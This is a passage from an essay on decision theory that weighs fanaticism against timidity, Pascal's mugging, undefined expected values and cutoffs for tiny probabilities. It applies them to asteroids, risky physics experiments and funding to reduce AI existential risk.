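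Limits can also make choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. If the limit applies to all the good in the universe, the value of lifting a billion people out of poverty depends on how well life has gone in distant galaxies. Wilkinson (2022), *In defense of fanaticism*, includes events in ancient Egypt among these seemingly irrelevant things.

Beckstead and Thomas give another argument against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but if it switches on there will be a 1% chance of a fault, and then it will save only 999. That seems clearly better. She then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if there is a fault, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and nobody if there is a fault. So if every change was an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving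 10¹⁰⁰³ lives must be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000, and anyone who is timid about that choice has to say which change was not an improvement.

### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism, the view that even the tiniest chance of a large enough payoff is better than any certain good. He argues that the alternatives are worse, not that fanaticism feels right. For example, anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's, and may have to rank gambles differently because of a tiny change in probability.

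Fanaticism has serious problems too. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. That is ten lives on average, so a fanatic who counts expected lives would support the charity and let someone die whom she could certainly have saved. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a stranger in a pub uses plausible claims about the long-term future to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. If 10⁵⁰ people might live in the future, even a 1 in 10⁴⁰ improvement in their chances is worth ten billion lives on average. But refusing might also improve their chances, and nobody can estimate either effect to forty decimal places.

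The expected value may be undefined. A reader of Chappell's essay worked out that if the risk of extinction in the Nth century is about 1 in N, the average length of humanity's future is infinite. In this example, humanity has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving for 1,000 centuries, but ever longer and less likely futures keep adding to the average. If some of those futures are wonderful and others are terrible, the total may depend on the order in which we add them. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence supports something like this. Someone who relied on expected value alone could then never say that any real option was better than another.

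Fanaticism avoids some inconsistencies but may leave its supporters unable to decide anything. Rejecting it keeps ordinary choices manageable but leads to strange results near a cutoff or a limit. Philosophers haven't settled which is worse. A sceptic can leave the question open if her decision would be the same either way.

### Which real risks are affected

Lewis proposes that nobody should call a probability of 1 in a million or more a mugging, because people act sensibly on such probabilities all the time. These are his rough figures:

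| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An engine fails on a typical airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given flight | Below 1 in a million |
| A planet-killing asteroid hits the Earth in a given century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |

Pilots practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience, and hardly anyone thinks this training rests on a philosophical trick. We may spend too much on some precautions like this, but that would be because their benefits are too small to justify the expense, which we can check with an ordinary calculation.

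The sceptic can check whether an argument relies on vast stakes by counting only people alive now. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion of them is an expected loss of eight million lives. That deserves attention even without counting future generations, so the puzzles about tiny probabilities don't affect it. The same is true of asteroids, where a 1 in 10 million chance per century of killing everyone is an expected loss of 800 lives, which is enough to justify paying for some telescopes.

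By contrast, whether someone accepts fanaticism matters a great deal for a physics experiment with a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If we count only people alive now, the expected loss is eight lives, and the knowledge gained might be worth that. If we count 10⁵⁰ possible future people, the expected loss is 10⁴¹ lives and nobody should run the experiment. Accepting fanaticism matters even more for Bentham's Bulldog's claim about lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰, a reduction worth less than one life if we count only the living.

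The size of the group that acts also matters. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the spending saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a judgment nobody can test directly, but a government that accepts it could justify the spending without being fanatical.

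If the effect is proportional to the money, a $100 donation has a 1 in a trillion chance of making the difference. It still costs $12,500 per expected life saved, but that chance is far below every cutoff in the table except Monton's. If all ten million donors decided not to give for this reason, they would never raise the $1 billion. So a cutoff that makes sense for one person's gambles can prevent a group from doing something that all its members think is worthwhile.

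Greaves and MacAskill defend acting on small probabilities by pointing out that people wear seat belts, although driving 500 miles carries only about a 1 in a million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people wear them to reduce their risk of dying over a lifetime of driving. At 10,000 miles a year for fifty years, that risk is about 1 in 1,000. The reply seems right, so seat belts don't show that people would make a sacrifice for a single 1 in a million chance. But a donor can think of her gift as part of a larger effort, just as a driver thinks of one journey as part of a lifetime of driving.

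However, she can't take credit for the whole effort. If a project already has all the researchers it can use, its good chance of success is no reason for her to join, because she would add nothing. She has to ask how much difference her own contribution would make, and that difference may be small even when the project as a whole is well worth doing.
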